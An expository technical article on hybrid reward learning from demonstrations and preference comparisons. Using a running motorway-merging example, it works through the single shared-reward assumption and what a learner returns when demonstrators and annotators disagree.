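# Whose Reward Function Is Learned When Demonstrations and Preference Answers Come from Different People

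## What is a reward learner that uses both demonstrations and preference answers?

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning that infers from human data what goal a system should pursue. Engineers use it when they cannot write the goal down themselves. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg, where it is unclear which function of the robot's sensor readings would express that goal. People can still show the robot how to do it, or watch two attempts and pick the better one. A *hybrid reward learner* learns from both kinds of data.

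Suppose, as a running example, that a company is building a self-driving car and wants it to merge well onto a motorway. Driving instructors merge while the car records them. Passengers then watch two recorded merges at a time and say which they prefer. Each recorded merge is a *trajectory*, a complete sequence of situations (where the cars are, how fast they move) and actions (steering, braking, accelerating). A *demonstration* is a trajectory that an instructor produces to show how merging should be done, and a *preference answer* is a passenger's choice of the better merge. The instructors are the demonstrators, and the passengers are the annotators, the usual word for people who label data.

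The company wants a *reward function*, a rule that gives each trajectory a number. The car then practises in simulation, and a training procedure called reinforcement learning shifts its behaviour towards merges with higher numbers. In robotics the rule is often very simple. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) multiply each of a handful of measurable features of the trajectory by a weight and add up the results, so learning the reward function means learning the weights. Suppose a merge earns 0.2 points for every metre of space it leaves to the car behind and loses 0.5 points for every second of delay. Merge A leaves 20 metres and causes 4 seconds of delay, so it scores 4 − 2 = 2 points. Merge B leaves 5 metres and causes 2 seconds of delay, so it scores 1 − 1 = 0.

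### From demonstrations to a reward function

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the search for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. It reverses reinforcement learning, which starts from a reward function and searches for good behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formulated the problem in 2000. According to the survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they wanted to model how people and animals learn and to give an artificial agent a reward that would make it act successfully.

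Copying the instructors directly would be simpler than learning a reward function, but it works well only in situations like those they demonstrated. Bıyık and colleagues describe a car that has learned to imitate a few merges and then meets a driver more aggressive than anyone in the recordings. Matching the demonstrations now causes an accident. A reward function is often a much shorter description of behaviour than a list of what to do in every situation, and it still ranks the options in new situations.

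To get from behaviour to reward, the learner needs an assumption about how the two hang together. The common one is that demonstrators are good at what they do, though not perfect, and that better trajectories are exponentially more likely:

P(trajectory) is proportional to exp(β × R(trajectory))

Here R is the reward function and β, the *rationality coefficient*, measures how reliably the person's behaviour follows it. With β = 1, a merge worth one point more than another is about 2.7 times as likely to appear among the demonstrations. With β = 0, all merges are equally likely and the recordings carry no information about what the instructor values. With a very high β, the instructor almost always drives the best available merge. Given a value of β, the learner searches for weights that make the recorded merges probable.

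The assumption of near-optimal behaviour is strong. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, point out that it fails for people who are still learning the task, which is a good reason to record instructors rather than their pupils. A deeper problem is that many reward functions can explain the same behaviour, even when the drivers are flawless, as *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. For example, a reward function that gave every merge the same number would make the instructors' merges optimal, along with all others. Demonstrations also constrain the reward only along the path that the expert took, as Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) observe in *MAVRL*. If an instructor never cuts in front of a lorry, the demonstrations don't show how bad that would be compared with,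 say, stopping at the end of the ramp.

### From preference answers to a reward function

Preference answers can fill such gaps, because the company chooses which merges to show. The standard way to read them is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which makes the chance of preferring one option depend only on the difference between the two rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (R(A) − R(B))))

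The right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. With β = 1 and rewards of 2 and 0 for the two merges above, the difference is 2, exp(−2) is about 0.135, and 1 / 1.135 gives 0.88. So a passenger with this reward function picks merge A in about 88 of 100 such comparisons. The probability is 0.5 when the difference is 0, 0.73 when it is 1, and 0.98 when it is 4.

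Christiano and colleagues compare learning from preference answers to the Elo rating system in chess, in which the gap between two players' ratings estimates how likely one is to beat the other. Trajectories take the place of players, and each preference answer is the result of a game. The learner adjusts the reward function until the probabilities it implies fit the recorded answers as closely as possible.

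Annotators also make mistakes even when one option is plainly better, and the formula doesn't account for a constant rate of such errors. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 0.88 to 0.84.

The formula uses only the difference in reward, so adding 10 points to every merge doesn't change the result. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) write in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparisons can identify differences in reward but cannot identify its level, however much data there is.

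### Why engineers combine them

The two kinds of data have nearly opposite strengths. An answer to a two-way comparison carries at most one bit, the information in a single toss of a fair coin, and less if the person answering cannot tell the options apart. Bıyık and colleagues imagine a car that has learned only that its owner likes to merge at between 20 and 30 miles per hour. It tries to halve that range by asking whether 24.9 or 25.1 would be better. In theory the question is efficient, because either answer would rule out half the range, but a person cannot tell the two speeds apart, so the reply is nearly random.

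Preference answers are quick to give. The contractors who worked for Christiano and colleagues took three to five seconds for an average comparison. That rate gives 720 to 1,200 comparisons an hour, and therefore at most 1,200 bits of information. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) estimated the actual yield at only a few hundred bits per hour.

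A demonstration carries far more information than a comparison. If there were 64 ways to merge, all equally likely beforehand, seeing which one the instructor drives would supply six bits, and real merges have many more possibilities because speed and position vary at every moment. Some of that information reflects habit or a twitch of the wheel rather than the reward. Still, one demonstration can rule out regions of possible weights that would take dozens of comparisons to exclude.

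Demonstrations require more skill than preference answers. Ibarz and colleagues note that demonstrators have to know the task and how to perform it, whereas feedback "only requires the ability to judge outcomes". Christiano and colleagues give the example of robots with many joints and a very non-human shape, which hardly anyone could steer by hand, though most people could recognise a good performance. Liu and colleagues remark that with text, too, it is often much easier to compare two candidate replies than to write an ideal one. Palan (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, notes that both sources have drawbacks in robotics, because good demonstrations are hard to get and binary answers are an inefficient way to learn a complicated function.

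Palan's remedy, a method called DemPref that Bıyık and colleagues later developed further, uses each kind of data for what it does well. It first uses the demonstrations to form a rough belief about the weights, such as that the person cares a lot about space and somewhat about time. It then asks the person to compare two trajectories, chosen so that the answer will sharpen that belief most. It updates the belief after each answer and keeps asking until another question would no longer justify the effort of answering it. Bıyık and colleagues proved that, under their model of human behaviour, this order yields at least as much information as asking the questions first. This is because the learner can choose more informative questions once it has a rough idea of the weights, while a demonstration is equally informative whenever it is given.

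Newer methods learn from more kinds of feedback. MAVRL, a system by Baur and colleagues, combines demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and emergency stops, and treats them all as evidence about a single hidden reward function.

### Two jobs, two groups of people

DemPref doesn't require two groups of people. Bıyık and colleagues describe a single human throughout, who first gives demonstrations and then answers preference questions so that the robot can learn that person's reward function. Larger projects split the two roles because demonstrating takes more skill. A company needs a few good demonstrators but a great many preference answers, which almost anyone can give. Ibarz and colleagues distinguish an "expert" from an "annotator" when describing their training procedure, though they note that the two may be the same person. In their trials with human feedback, the annotators were hired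 contractors.

In Poutine, a real driving system, the demonstrations and the judgements came from different groups, as in the example. Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2025), in *Poutine*, entered the system in a competition run by the driverless-car company Waymo. It learned first from 83 hours of ordinary driving in Japan and 11 hours of rare, difficult scenes from Waymo's own records, which included both manual and autonomous trips. Its makers then refined it with judgements by Waymo's trained raters on 479 further scenes. As Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) explain in *WOD-E2E*, the raters started each trajectory at ten points and took off two for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time and one for needless braking or inefficiency. Poutine is related to the hybrid reward learner but differs from it in two ways: the raters gave scores instead of choosing between two options, and the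 system imitated the recorded driving without inferring a reward from it.

Developers divide the training of language models into similar stages. Liu and colleagues describe the usual sequence, in which developers first train the model to imitate replies that people wrote as good examples, then fit a reward function to comparisons between the model's replies, and finally train the model to score highly on that function.

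There is some reason to expect drivers and passengers to differ. Bıyık and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Basu and others, which suggests that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they do in their own demonstrations. If one person can want different things as a driver and as a passenger, we can't assume that separately recruited groups will agree.

### What the numbers mean

Knowing how much the numbers in a reward function mean helps us understand what happens when the groups disagree. Economists and philosophers faced the same question long ago about *utility functions*, which assign numbers to outcomes to represent a person's preferences.

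An *ordinal* utility function represents only the order of outcomes. If a passenger ranks a smooth merge above a slow one and a slow one above a dead stop on the ramp, then 3, 2 and 1 represent this ranking, and so do 100, 2 and 1. Averages of such numbers are meaningless, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows with two gambles. An even chance of outcomes numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, while an even chance of 0 and 5 averages 2.5. Relabelling the 5 as 10 keeps the order the same but raises the second average to 5, which is now the higher of the two. When the outcome of a manoeuvre is uncertain, a car has to weigh the possible outcomes by their probabilities, so it needs more than an order.

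A *cardinal* utility function also gives the relative sizes of the steps between outcomes. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s how to find these sizes using gambles. Suppose the passenger is indifferent between a slow merge for certain and a lottery with a three-quarters chance of a smooth merge and a one-quarter chance of a dead stop. If the dead stop has a utility of 0 and the smooth merge has a utility of 1, the slow merge has a utility of 0.75.

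Their theorem says when this works in general. A person's preferences over lotteries must satisfy four conditions:

- The person can compare any two options.
- The preferences do not run in circles.
- For any three options in order of preference, some lottery between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.
- Mixing the same third option, with the same probability, into two lotteries does not reverse the preference between them.

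If and only if all four hold, the person's choices maximise the expected value of some utility function. The preferences fix that function only up to a *positive affine transformation*. Multiplying all its values by the same positive constant and adding another constant, u′ = a × u + b, gives a function that represents the person exactly as well. With a = 4 and b = 1, the values 0, 0.75 and 1 become 1, 4 and 5.

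Temperature scales work the same way. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit means multiplying by 1.8 and adding 32, so 10, 20 and 30 degrees become 50, 68 and 86. The step from 20 to 30 equals the step from 10 to 20 on both scales. But 20 is twice 10, while 68 is not twice 50, so whether one day is "twice as warm" as another depends on the scale. The zero and the unit are conventions, so only ratios of differences stay the same after conversion.

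The zero and unit of a learned reward are similarly arbitrary. The zero drops out of the Bradley–Terry formula. The unit does too unless something else fixes β, because doubling every reward and halving β leaves each probability unchanged. Ibarz and colleagues therefore call the scale of their learned reward arbitrary and reset it at regular intervals during training. This is harmless for one person but not between two people, because each person's preferences leave the unit open separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two travellers with identical preferences, including over lotteries. One may regard the top choice as a dream come true and the other as the best of a bad lot.

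The passengers' weights, given earlier as 0.2 points per metre and minus 0.5 per second, favour merge A by 2 points to 0. Suppose the instructors think hesitation on a ramp is dangerous, so they value a metre at 0.1 points and a second at minus 1. Merge A then scores −2 and merge B scores −1.5, so the instructors prefer B and demonstrate it when they drive. Disagreement among annotators alone is already a problem for the usual methods. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes these methods as treating the people who answer as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a common truth. A hybrid reward learner adds the demonstrators to the same pool and still produces one set of weights, which leaves open whose reward function it learns when instructors and passengers want different things.

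## Where does the assumption of one shared reward enter?

The learner treats the instructors and the passengers as one person when it combines their data. It computes the probability of the instructors' demonstrations under a candidate reward function, computes the probability of the passengers' preference answers under the same candidate, and multiplies the two. Using the same candidate for both is the *shared-reward assumption*, the premise that all the data came from people pursuing the same reward function. The assumption is easy to overlook because it appears in the notation only as a missing index on the symbol for the reward function.

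### One formula for every kind of feedback

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) generalized the calculation in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. They treat whatever a person does around a robot as a choice among options.

The *choice set* contains the options the person could have taken. When a passenger compares two merges, the set is those two merges, and the company knows both. But when an instructor demonstrates a merge, the set contains every merge the instructor could have driven. Nobody can list them all, so the company has to guess the set, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can spoil the inference. For instance, if a lorry blocked the gap ahead, a late merge may have been the only one available, in which case we can infer little from it about what the instructor values.

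The *grounding function*, written ψ, translates each option into a trajectory, because the reward function assigns numbers only to trajectories. It changes nothing for demonstrations and comparisons, where an option such as a merge is already a trajectory. It matters for feedback such as an off switch, which a person watching a robot can press or leave alone. Pressing the switch translates into a trajectory in which the robot stays where it is until time runs out, and leaving it alone translates into the trajectory the robot was about to complete. Pressing the switch is therefore equivalent to a preference answer that favors the first trajectory over the second.

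The *Boltzmann likelihood* gives the probability of each choice c from the set C:

P(c given r) = exp(β × r(ψ(c))) / sum of exp(β × r(ψ(c′))) over all options c′ in C

The Boltzmann likelihood reduces to the Bradley–Terry model when there are two options, and to the formula for demonstrations when the options are all possible trajectories. Jeon and colleagues justify its exponential shape by imagining a person whose choices are, on average, within some margin of the best option. Among all patterns of choice with that average, the Boltzmann likelihood adds the least further structure. A wider margin means a lower β.

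To combine signals of different kinds, they multiply:

P(all signals given r) = product over i of [ exp(β_i × r(ψ_i(c_i))) / sum of exp(β_i × r(ψ_i(c))) over all c in C_i ]

Each signal i has its own choice, choice set, grounding function and rationality coefficient, but the reward r has no index, so it is the same for every signal. In this model, a distracted passenger and an attentive instructor can differ in reliability and in the options available to them, but they must have the same reward function.

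Jeon and colleagues state one condition for the product, that the signals are independent given the reward. Once we know r, we learn nothing more about one signal from another. The shared-reward assumption enters with the words "the reward". It is reasonable in their example of one human who demonstrates a task, later corrects the robot and finally switches it off. It is less obviously reasonable in another of their examples, where a robot finds an untrodden carpet and infers that people have avoided walking on it. A whole household may have produced that evidence, but the formula still uses a single r.

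They acknowledge the gap in their remarks on broader impact, noting that designers and end-users may have different objectives, that most systems have several stakeholders, and that "what it means to do ethical preference aggregation remains an open problem".

### The same formula with two reward functions

Write r_D for the demonstrators' reward function and r_P for the annotators'. The likelihood becomes

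P(demonstrations, answers given r_D, r_P) = P(demonstrations given r_D) × P(answers given r_P)

and the usual formula is the special case r_D = r_P.

A learner that keeps both functions also needs a prior, which is a belief, held before seeing any data, about how the two are related. The usual method gives any difference between them a probability of zero, so no amount of data can reveal one. If a company instead believed that the two functions were unrelated, the demonstrations would give it no information about what passengers want, and merging the data would gain nothing. Between these extremes, the more the company expects the groups to agree, the more each group's data affect its estimate of the other's reward.

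In the running example, the special case of one shared reward function fits the data worse than separate functions do. The passengers score merge A 2 points above merge B, and the instructors score B half a point above A. Suppose that these are the only possible merges and that β is 1 for everyone. One instructor demonstrates B, and one passenger prefers A. If each group has its own reward function, the demonstration has probability 0.62 and the preference answer has probability 0.88, so their product is 0.55. With one shared function, the product can't exceed 0.25, which it reaches when A and B score the same.

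A poor fit like this may go unnoticed, because the learner can attribute a consistent difference in aims to careless driving by the instructors. If it sets the instructors' β to zero and uses the passengers' reward function, the demonstration has a probability of 0.5 whatever the instructor wanted, and the product rises to 0.44.

Several researchers have indexed β by person, but not r. Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, observe that reward learning typically assumes a single teacher, although real systems often question many. Their teachers vary in rationality, and they found, to their surprise, that asking the less rational ones is often more informative. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, let β depend on the type and source of the feedback, so that two answers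 from the same person share a value, but they keep r the same for everyone. Indexing by person is evidently not technically difficult, so leaving the index off r is a modelling decision.

### Merging everything at once

MAVRL, the system of Baur and colleagues, is the most direct application of the product. It starts from a prior over reward functions and multiplies it by one likelihood for each of its four kinds of feedback:

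- For comparisons, it uses the Bradley–Terry model.
- For demonstrations, it goes through the trajectory step by step. The probability of each action rises exponentially with the best total reward still obtainable after it.
- For ratings, it supposes that the person feels the trajectory's reward with some random error and gives three stars, say, if the result lies between two thresholds. The learner estimates the thresholds too.
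- For emergency stops, the chance that a supervisor intervenes grows with the reward that the machine has thrown away so far, and older mistakes count for less.

A neural network outputs an average reward and a degree of uncertainty for every situation and action, and training fits the network to all four likelihoods together.

Baur and colleagues see it as an advantage that nobody has to decide by hand how much one demonstration should count against, say, 25 comparisons. The likelihoods determine this from the amount of data and the assumed noise. That is the right way to weigh evidence about a single reward function. But if the data come from two groups with different aims, the same calculation also determines how much each group counts, based on how much data the company happened to collect from each.

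### Demonstrations first, answers second

Palan's DemPref arrives at a similar product in stages. After the demonstrations, the belief in a set of weights w is

b₀(w) is proportional to P(w) × exp(β_D × total reward of the demonstrations under w)

and each answer then multiplies the belief by its own likelihood:

b_new(w) is proportional to P(answer given w) × b_old(w)

Multiplication gives the same result in any order, so for a fixed set of data the learner ends up with the same belief as if it had multiplied everything at once. The order affects only which questions the learner asks. As in the product of Jeon and colleagues, β can differ between the two stages, but w must be the same in both. In most of their experiments, Bıyık and colleagues set β_D to 0.02, compared with 1 for preference answers, so an extra point of reward makes a trajectory only 2% more likely to appear as a demonstration.

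Palan also describes a variant in which each question shows two new trajectories next to the person's own demonstration. The person ranks all three, and the top-ranked one takes the demonstration's place in the next question. One person can use this to improve on a clumsy first attempt. If a company took demonstrations from instructors and rankings from passengers, the passengers would be ranking the instructors' driving.

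### A base policy and a tilt

Developers of language models don't usually multiply likelihoods. Imitating written examples gives the model a *base policy* π_base, a rule that assigns a probability to every possible reply y. The reward function r learned from preference answers then shifts these probabilities:

π(y) is proportional to π_base(y) × exp(λ × r(y))

Here λ is the *tilt strength*, which sets how far the reward can move the model away from the behaviour it learned from demonstrations. The model simply imitates the demonstrations when λ = 0, and as λ becomes very large it picks the highest-reward reply among those to which the base policy gives nonzero probability.

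The formula is the exact solution to a compromise. Developers want a high average reward, and they also want the model to stay near the base policy, so they maximise

average of r(y) − (1/λ) × average of log(π(y) / π_base(y))

where both averages run over replies drawn from π. The second average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two policies are identical and grows as they move apart. Putting everything under one average gives −(1/λ) times the average of log(π(y) / (π_base(y) × exp(λ × r(y)))). Apart from a constant, this is −(1/λ) times the divergence between π and the tilted policy, so it is highest when π is the tilted policy. Chen, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *CLIFT*, state the same objective for a humanoid robot, writing β for what is 1/λ here.

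In the motorway example, a base policy that imitates the instructors chooses merge A 38% of the time. The passengers' reward function scores A 2 points higher than the alternative, so a tilt with λ = 0.25 raises A's share to 50%, and λ = 1 raises it to 82%. If the instructors had shared the passengers' reward function, the base policy would have chosen A 88% of the time, and a tilt with λ = 1 would have raised that to 98%. Under the shared-reward assumption, tilting only makes the policy more consistent in choosing what the demonstrators already preferred.

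Unlike the product of likelihoods, this formula represents the two groups separately and can be calculated without assuming r_D = r_P. The assumption enters when someone claims that the result is good by a single human standard. Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi (2025) make such a claim precise in *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They present their work as the first theoretical analysis of learning from demonstrations offline and then from preference answers online, and they name ChatGPT as the best-known product of that sequence.

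Their algorithm, BRIDGE, imitates the demonstrations, draws a region around the imitated policy that very probably contains the expert's true policy, and asks preference questions only about policies inside this region. The radius of the region shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of demonstrations. Macuglia and colleagues then bound the *regret*, the total reward lost over T rounds of questions compared with always using the best policy. Up to constants and slowly growing factors, it is at most

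√T × √(log(1 + T/n)) + √T / √(n × γ)

where γ is the smallest non-zero probability with which the expert visits any part of the task. For a fixed T, both terms go to zero as n grows, so enough demonstrations make the online learning phase nearly free of mistakes.

The proof by Macuglia and colleagues relies on using π* for both the policy that generates the demonstrations and the policy that scores highest under the reward function behind the preference answers. Suppose that instructors always drive merge B while passengers prefer A by 2 points. As demonstrations accumulate, the region shrinks around "always drive B". Passengers then lose 2 points per round, or 2T over T rounds, and they can't correct this because BRIDGE's queries no longer include policies that drive A. More demonstrations make this outcome more certain, which reverses the theorem's practical implication.

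### What merging gains when the assumption holds

If everyone does share a reward function, combining the data can save a lot of effort. Palan tested DemPref with simulated users in three tasks: driving on a highway, landing a spacecraft, and reaching for a target with a robot arm. For each task, Palan chose true reward weights, computed optimal demonstrations for them, generated preference answers from the same weights, and measured how closely the direction of the learned weights matched that of the true ones. With one demonstration and 10 questions, DemPref came as close as a learner without demonstrations did after 30 questions in the driving task, 35 in the landing task and 20 in the reaching task. Additional demonstrations helped less reliably. In the reaching task, three were worse than one, which Palan attributes to the difficulty of demonstrating that task well.

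Palan then asked 15 people to train a real robot arm in two ways, once with five demonstrations alone and once with one demonstration and 15 preference questions. Participants judged the robot trained the second way better at the task and preferred that method, though they did not find it easier. Many had trouble steering the arm. The robots trained only on demonstrations often didn't reach for the target, because the learner had overestimated how much people cared about avoiding an obstacle. Each participant supplied both kinds of data, and DemPref learned a separate reward function for each of them, so the study never merged different people's aims.

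*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why demonstrations and comparisons complement each other. The researchers asked which reward functions remain possible after a given amount of feedback from a perfectly reliable teacher. After five pieces of feedback in a small grid world, demonstrations had excluded the most reward functions, since each one ranks a trajectory above all its alternatives. With unlimited feedback, comparisons exclude more, because they can also rank poor trajectories against each other, or trajectories that start in different places. Every piece of feedback narrows the possibilities only because all of it concerns the same reward weights.

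The results of Baur and colleagues are more mixed than their main finding, that all four kinds of feedback together give the strongest overall performance. They tested MAVRL in six simulated tasks, scoring random behaviour as 0 and a policy trained on the true reward as 100. With all four kinds, it scored between 93.5 and 100 and came first or close to first in four of the tasks. With only demonstrations and comparisons, it did less well. This combination beat the better of the two used alone in only one task, balancing a pole on a cart. In a spacecraft-landing task, demonstrations alone scored 115.7 and the combination scored 75.6. However, the combination recovered the reward function more accurately than either kind alone in two of the three grid worlds where Baur and colleagues measured this.

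Brown and colleagues found something similar with their method, LEOPARD, which treats a demonstration as better than anything the machine has done so far. LEOPARD beat two earlier ways of combining demonstrations and comparisons in all four of their simulated tasks. But no mixture of feedback was best in every task, and demonstrations alone did best in two. So adding a second kind of data doesn't guarantee better behaviour, even when the shared-reward assumption is true.

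When combining different kinds of feedback is useful, it helps to combine them in a single calculation. Baur and colleagues also learned a reward function from each kind of feedback separately and averaged the results. In one grid world, the averaged function scored 54.9, while the joint method scored 100. They attribute the failure of averaging partly to the different scales of the separately learned functions.

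### Who supplied the data in the tests

All these gains depend on where the data came from. Baur and colleagues simulated their feedback, using one true reward function to generate the demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stops. Brown and colleagues trained an artificial demonstrator on the true reward and used the same reward to generate the preference answers. Larian and colleagues assume a teacher who knows the true weights. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) covers six kinds of feedback in ten environments, also with simulated data. Simulation makes large experiments practical, but when a single true reward generates all the feedback, the shared-reward assumption is true by construction.

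Baur and colleagues tested what happens when the learner is wrong about the people giving feedback. They made one kind of feedback almost random while the learner went on treating it as reliable. With nearly random comparisons, MAVRL kept 90% of its performance in two grid worlds. With nearly random demonstrations, it kept 38% in one and 50% in the other. Unreliable demonstrations therefore did more damage than unreliable comparisons, which is a reason to worry about demonstrators with aims of their own. The experiment didn't test such demonstrators, though. A noisy demonstrator makes errors in all directions, whereas instructors who value speed would push the learner in the same direction every time.

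Tests with real people often fix the reward in advance. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), the researchers gave participants four objectives for a robot handling a mug: keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, and stay away from both a laptop and a person. Participants then answered questions about the robot, and the researchers checked how well the learner had recovered the assigned reward. Palan likewise told participants what the robot arm should achieve. In a later study, Bıyık and colleagues had people rank the relevant features before answering, to encourage each person to answer consistently. These precautions are sensible for testing a learning algorithm, but they remove much of the disagreement that would occur outside the laboratory.

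Annotators can apply a different standard from the official reward even when they can see its scores. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips of a simulated robot with each clip's true score displayed above it. In some comparisons most of them still chose the lower-scoring clip, because a high-scoring movement can look clumsy to a person watching.

Two studies from 2026 come closer to combining data from different people. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) combined each participant's demonstrations with a fixed initial set shared by all participants, and fitted one reward function to both. All of these data were demonstrations, however, and the study scored the result against a single true reward. Chen and colleagues used both demonstrations and preferences from humans. For each of three tasks, an operator in a virtual-reality headset steered a humanoid robot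 for two hours, and people made 100 comparisons between recorded attempts. Some of these attempts were the operators' own, so a judge could rate a demonstration below the robot's performance. But when Chen and colleagues retrained the robot, they labelled every demonstration as good regardless of the learned reward. The robot then succeeded almost every time at tasks such as putting an object in a box, where operators and judges would hardly disagree about what counts as success.

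The best-known hybrid learner whose demonstrators and annotators could be different people is still the one described in the Atari study by Ibarz and colleagues. None of these tests deliberately gave demonstrators and annotators different reward functions, which may be partly for a practical reason. Researchers judge a reward learner by comparing its output with the true reward, and with two groups they would first have to decide whose reward to use.

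## What does the learner return when the two groups disagree?

Suppose the car can merge in only two ways. In merge x it enters a small gap, and in merge y it waits for a larger one. A hundred driving instructors each demonstrate one merge, and 80 demonstrate x. Four hundred passengers each say which merge they prefer, and 120 (30%) choose x.

With β = 1, the reward difference r(x) − r(y) is the logarithm of the odds of choosing x. The instructors' odds are 80 to 20, so their difference is ln(4) = +1.39. The passengers' odds are 120 to 280, so theirs is ln(3/7) = −0.85.

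### One estimate that fits neither group

A hybrid learner that assumes a shared reward function finds the single reward difference that makes the two datasets together most probable. With the same β for everyone, a demonstration of x and an answer in favour of x count equally, so the learner pools all 500 choices, 200 of them for x, and returns ln(200/300) = −0.41. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) proposes this kind of pooling for language models, in a method that learns a reward and a policy by maximising the likelihood of demonstrations and preference answers together.

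The standard error of the pooled estimate is 1/√(500 × 0.4 × 0.6) = 0.09, which gives a 95% confidence interval from −0.58 to −0.23. This interval is narrow, but it excludes both the instructors' and the passengers' own values, +1.39 and −0.85.

More data would only narrow the interval around the same number. With ten times as many people in each group, it would run from −0.46 to −0.35. Statisticians call the number it narrows around a *pseudo-true parameter*, the setting at which a wrong model comes closest to the real distribution of the data. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes it as "the actual target of the fitting procedure under misspecification". The model is wrong here because no single reward difference fits both instructors choosing x 80% of the time and passengers choosing it 30%.

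The *sandwich* covariance, a standard correction for the error bars of wrong models, estimates how much −0.41 would vary if the company repeated the survey with groups of the same sizes. In this example, it changes the standard error only from 0.091 to 0.083. It doesn't measure how far −0.41 is from what anyone wants. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) contains a related result for annotators who do share one set of true scores but respond to them differently. A model that ignores those differences generally converges to a pseudo-true value too.

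The false confidence comes from the multiplication. The instructors' data alone give a standard error of 0.25, and the passengers' data alone give 0.11. The product gives 0.09, which is lower than either, even though the two sources contradict each other.

Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) explain in *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* that when two sources conflict, every candidate reward function makes at least one of them very improbable, so the product of the probabilities is low everywhere, "likely leading to garbage after normalization". In the merging example, two separate reward differences make the 500 choices about 2 × 10¹⁸ times as probable as the best shared difference does. Normalization, the division that makes the learner's probabilities add up to 1, hides this evidence of conflict because it compares shared reward functions only with each other.

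Krasheninnikov and colleagues conclude that a learner should become less certain when its sources conflict. In their example, Alice tells an assistant to book the shortest flight, but her past bookings suggest that she prefers the cheapest. At least one of these sources is misleading, so the assistant should treat every trade-off between price and time as possible and ask her. Asking works because both sources are about the same person's preferences. Instructors and passengers are different people, so both sources may be right about the group they come from, and asking either group another question would not settle which merge the car should make.

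Real reward models show a similar overconfidence. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets in which several annotators compared the same pairs of chatbot replies. Annotators disagreed about which reply was better in 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. Bradley–Terry reward models trained on these datasets favoured one reply about as strongly on contested pairs as on agreed ones, even when they were trained on every individual answer instead of the majority's choice. An existing large model, Skywork-Reward, gave its preferred reply an average 84% chance of winning where annotators agreed and 76% where most of them had called the pair a tie. In the merging example, an even split would produce a difference of zero, but a neural network that has to generalise across thousands of different prompts can fail to learn that.

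The pooled number need not be close to the average of what people want. It is close here, where weighting +1.39 and −0.85 by the size of each group gives −0.40, but only by luck. Suppose instead that 20 people in 100 value x above y by 10 points and the other 80 value y above x by 1 point. The average difference is +1.2 in favour of x, if it makes sense to average different people's points at all. The 20 choose x almost every time and the 80 choose it 27% of the time, so x gets about 42% of the choices and the pooled estimate is −0.34, which favours y. A population in which everyone had a difference of −0.34 would produce the same share, so a learner with one anonymous answer per person can't distinguish the two populations. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) states the general result: once annotators differ, no algorithm of this type can recover the average reward for every possible population,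 even with infinite data.

### How many votes each group gets

The pooled estimate favours y because there were more passengers than instructors. If the sample sizes were swapped, and 400 instructors and 100 passengers chose in the same proportions as before, x would get 350 of the 500 choices. The estimate would become +0.85 and the car would make merge x, although no one's preferences had changed. The estimate favours x when instructors supply more than 40% of the data. Since demonstrations cost more to collect than answers, a company with a fixed budget will usually end up well below that share, and the estimate will favour the passengers' choice.

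The rationality coefficient, β, has the same effect. The company might think that instructors, as professionals, choose more reliably. In the earlier example with 100 instructors and 400 passengers, assuming β = 2 for the instructors moves the estimate to −0.10, and assuming β = 4 moves it to +0.08.

We can work out exactly where the result flips. Starting from a difference of zero, the learner moves towards x if this sum is positive:

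β_D × (80 − 50) + 1 × (120 − 200) = 30 × β_D − 80

Each bracket compares the number of choices for x with an even split, and β_D is the coefficient for the instructors. In deciding which option comes out ahead, an instructor's choice counts twice when β_D = 2 and four times when β_D = 4. The sum is positive when β_D is above 2.67. In the robot experiments described earlier, Bıyık and colleagues mostly used 0.02 for demonstrations and 1 for answers. Those values would give an estimate of −0.84 here, almost exactly what the passengers want. Assuming a higher reliability also lowers the standard error. On the same 500 choices, it falls from 0.09 to 0.07 with β_D = 2 and to 0.05 with β_D = 4.

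When developers tilt a base policy instead, the weight is the tilt strength λ. A base policy that imitates the instructors chooses x with odds of 4 to 1. Tilting by the passengers' reward difference of −0.85 multiplies these odds by exp(−0.85 × λ). With λ = 1, the odds fall to 1.71 to 1, so the car still chooses x 63% of the time. With λ = 2, they fall to 0.73 to 1, and the car chooses x 42% of the time. The car chooses the two merges equally often at λ = 1.64.

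| Method | Setting | Result | Option ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling | 100 instructors, 400 passengers, β = 1 for all | −0.41 | y |
| Pooling | 400 instructors, 100 passengers, β = 1 for all | +0.85 | x |
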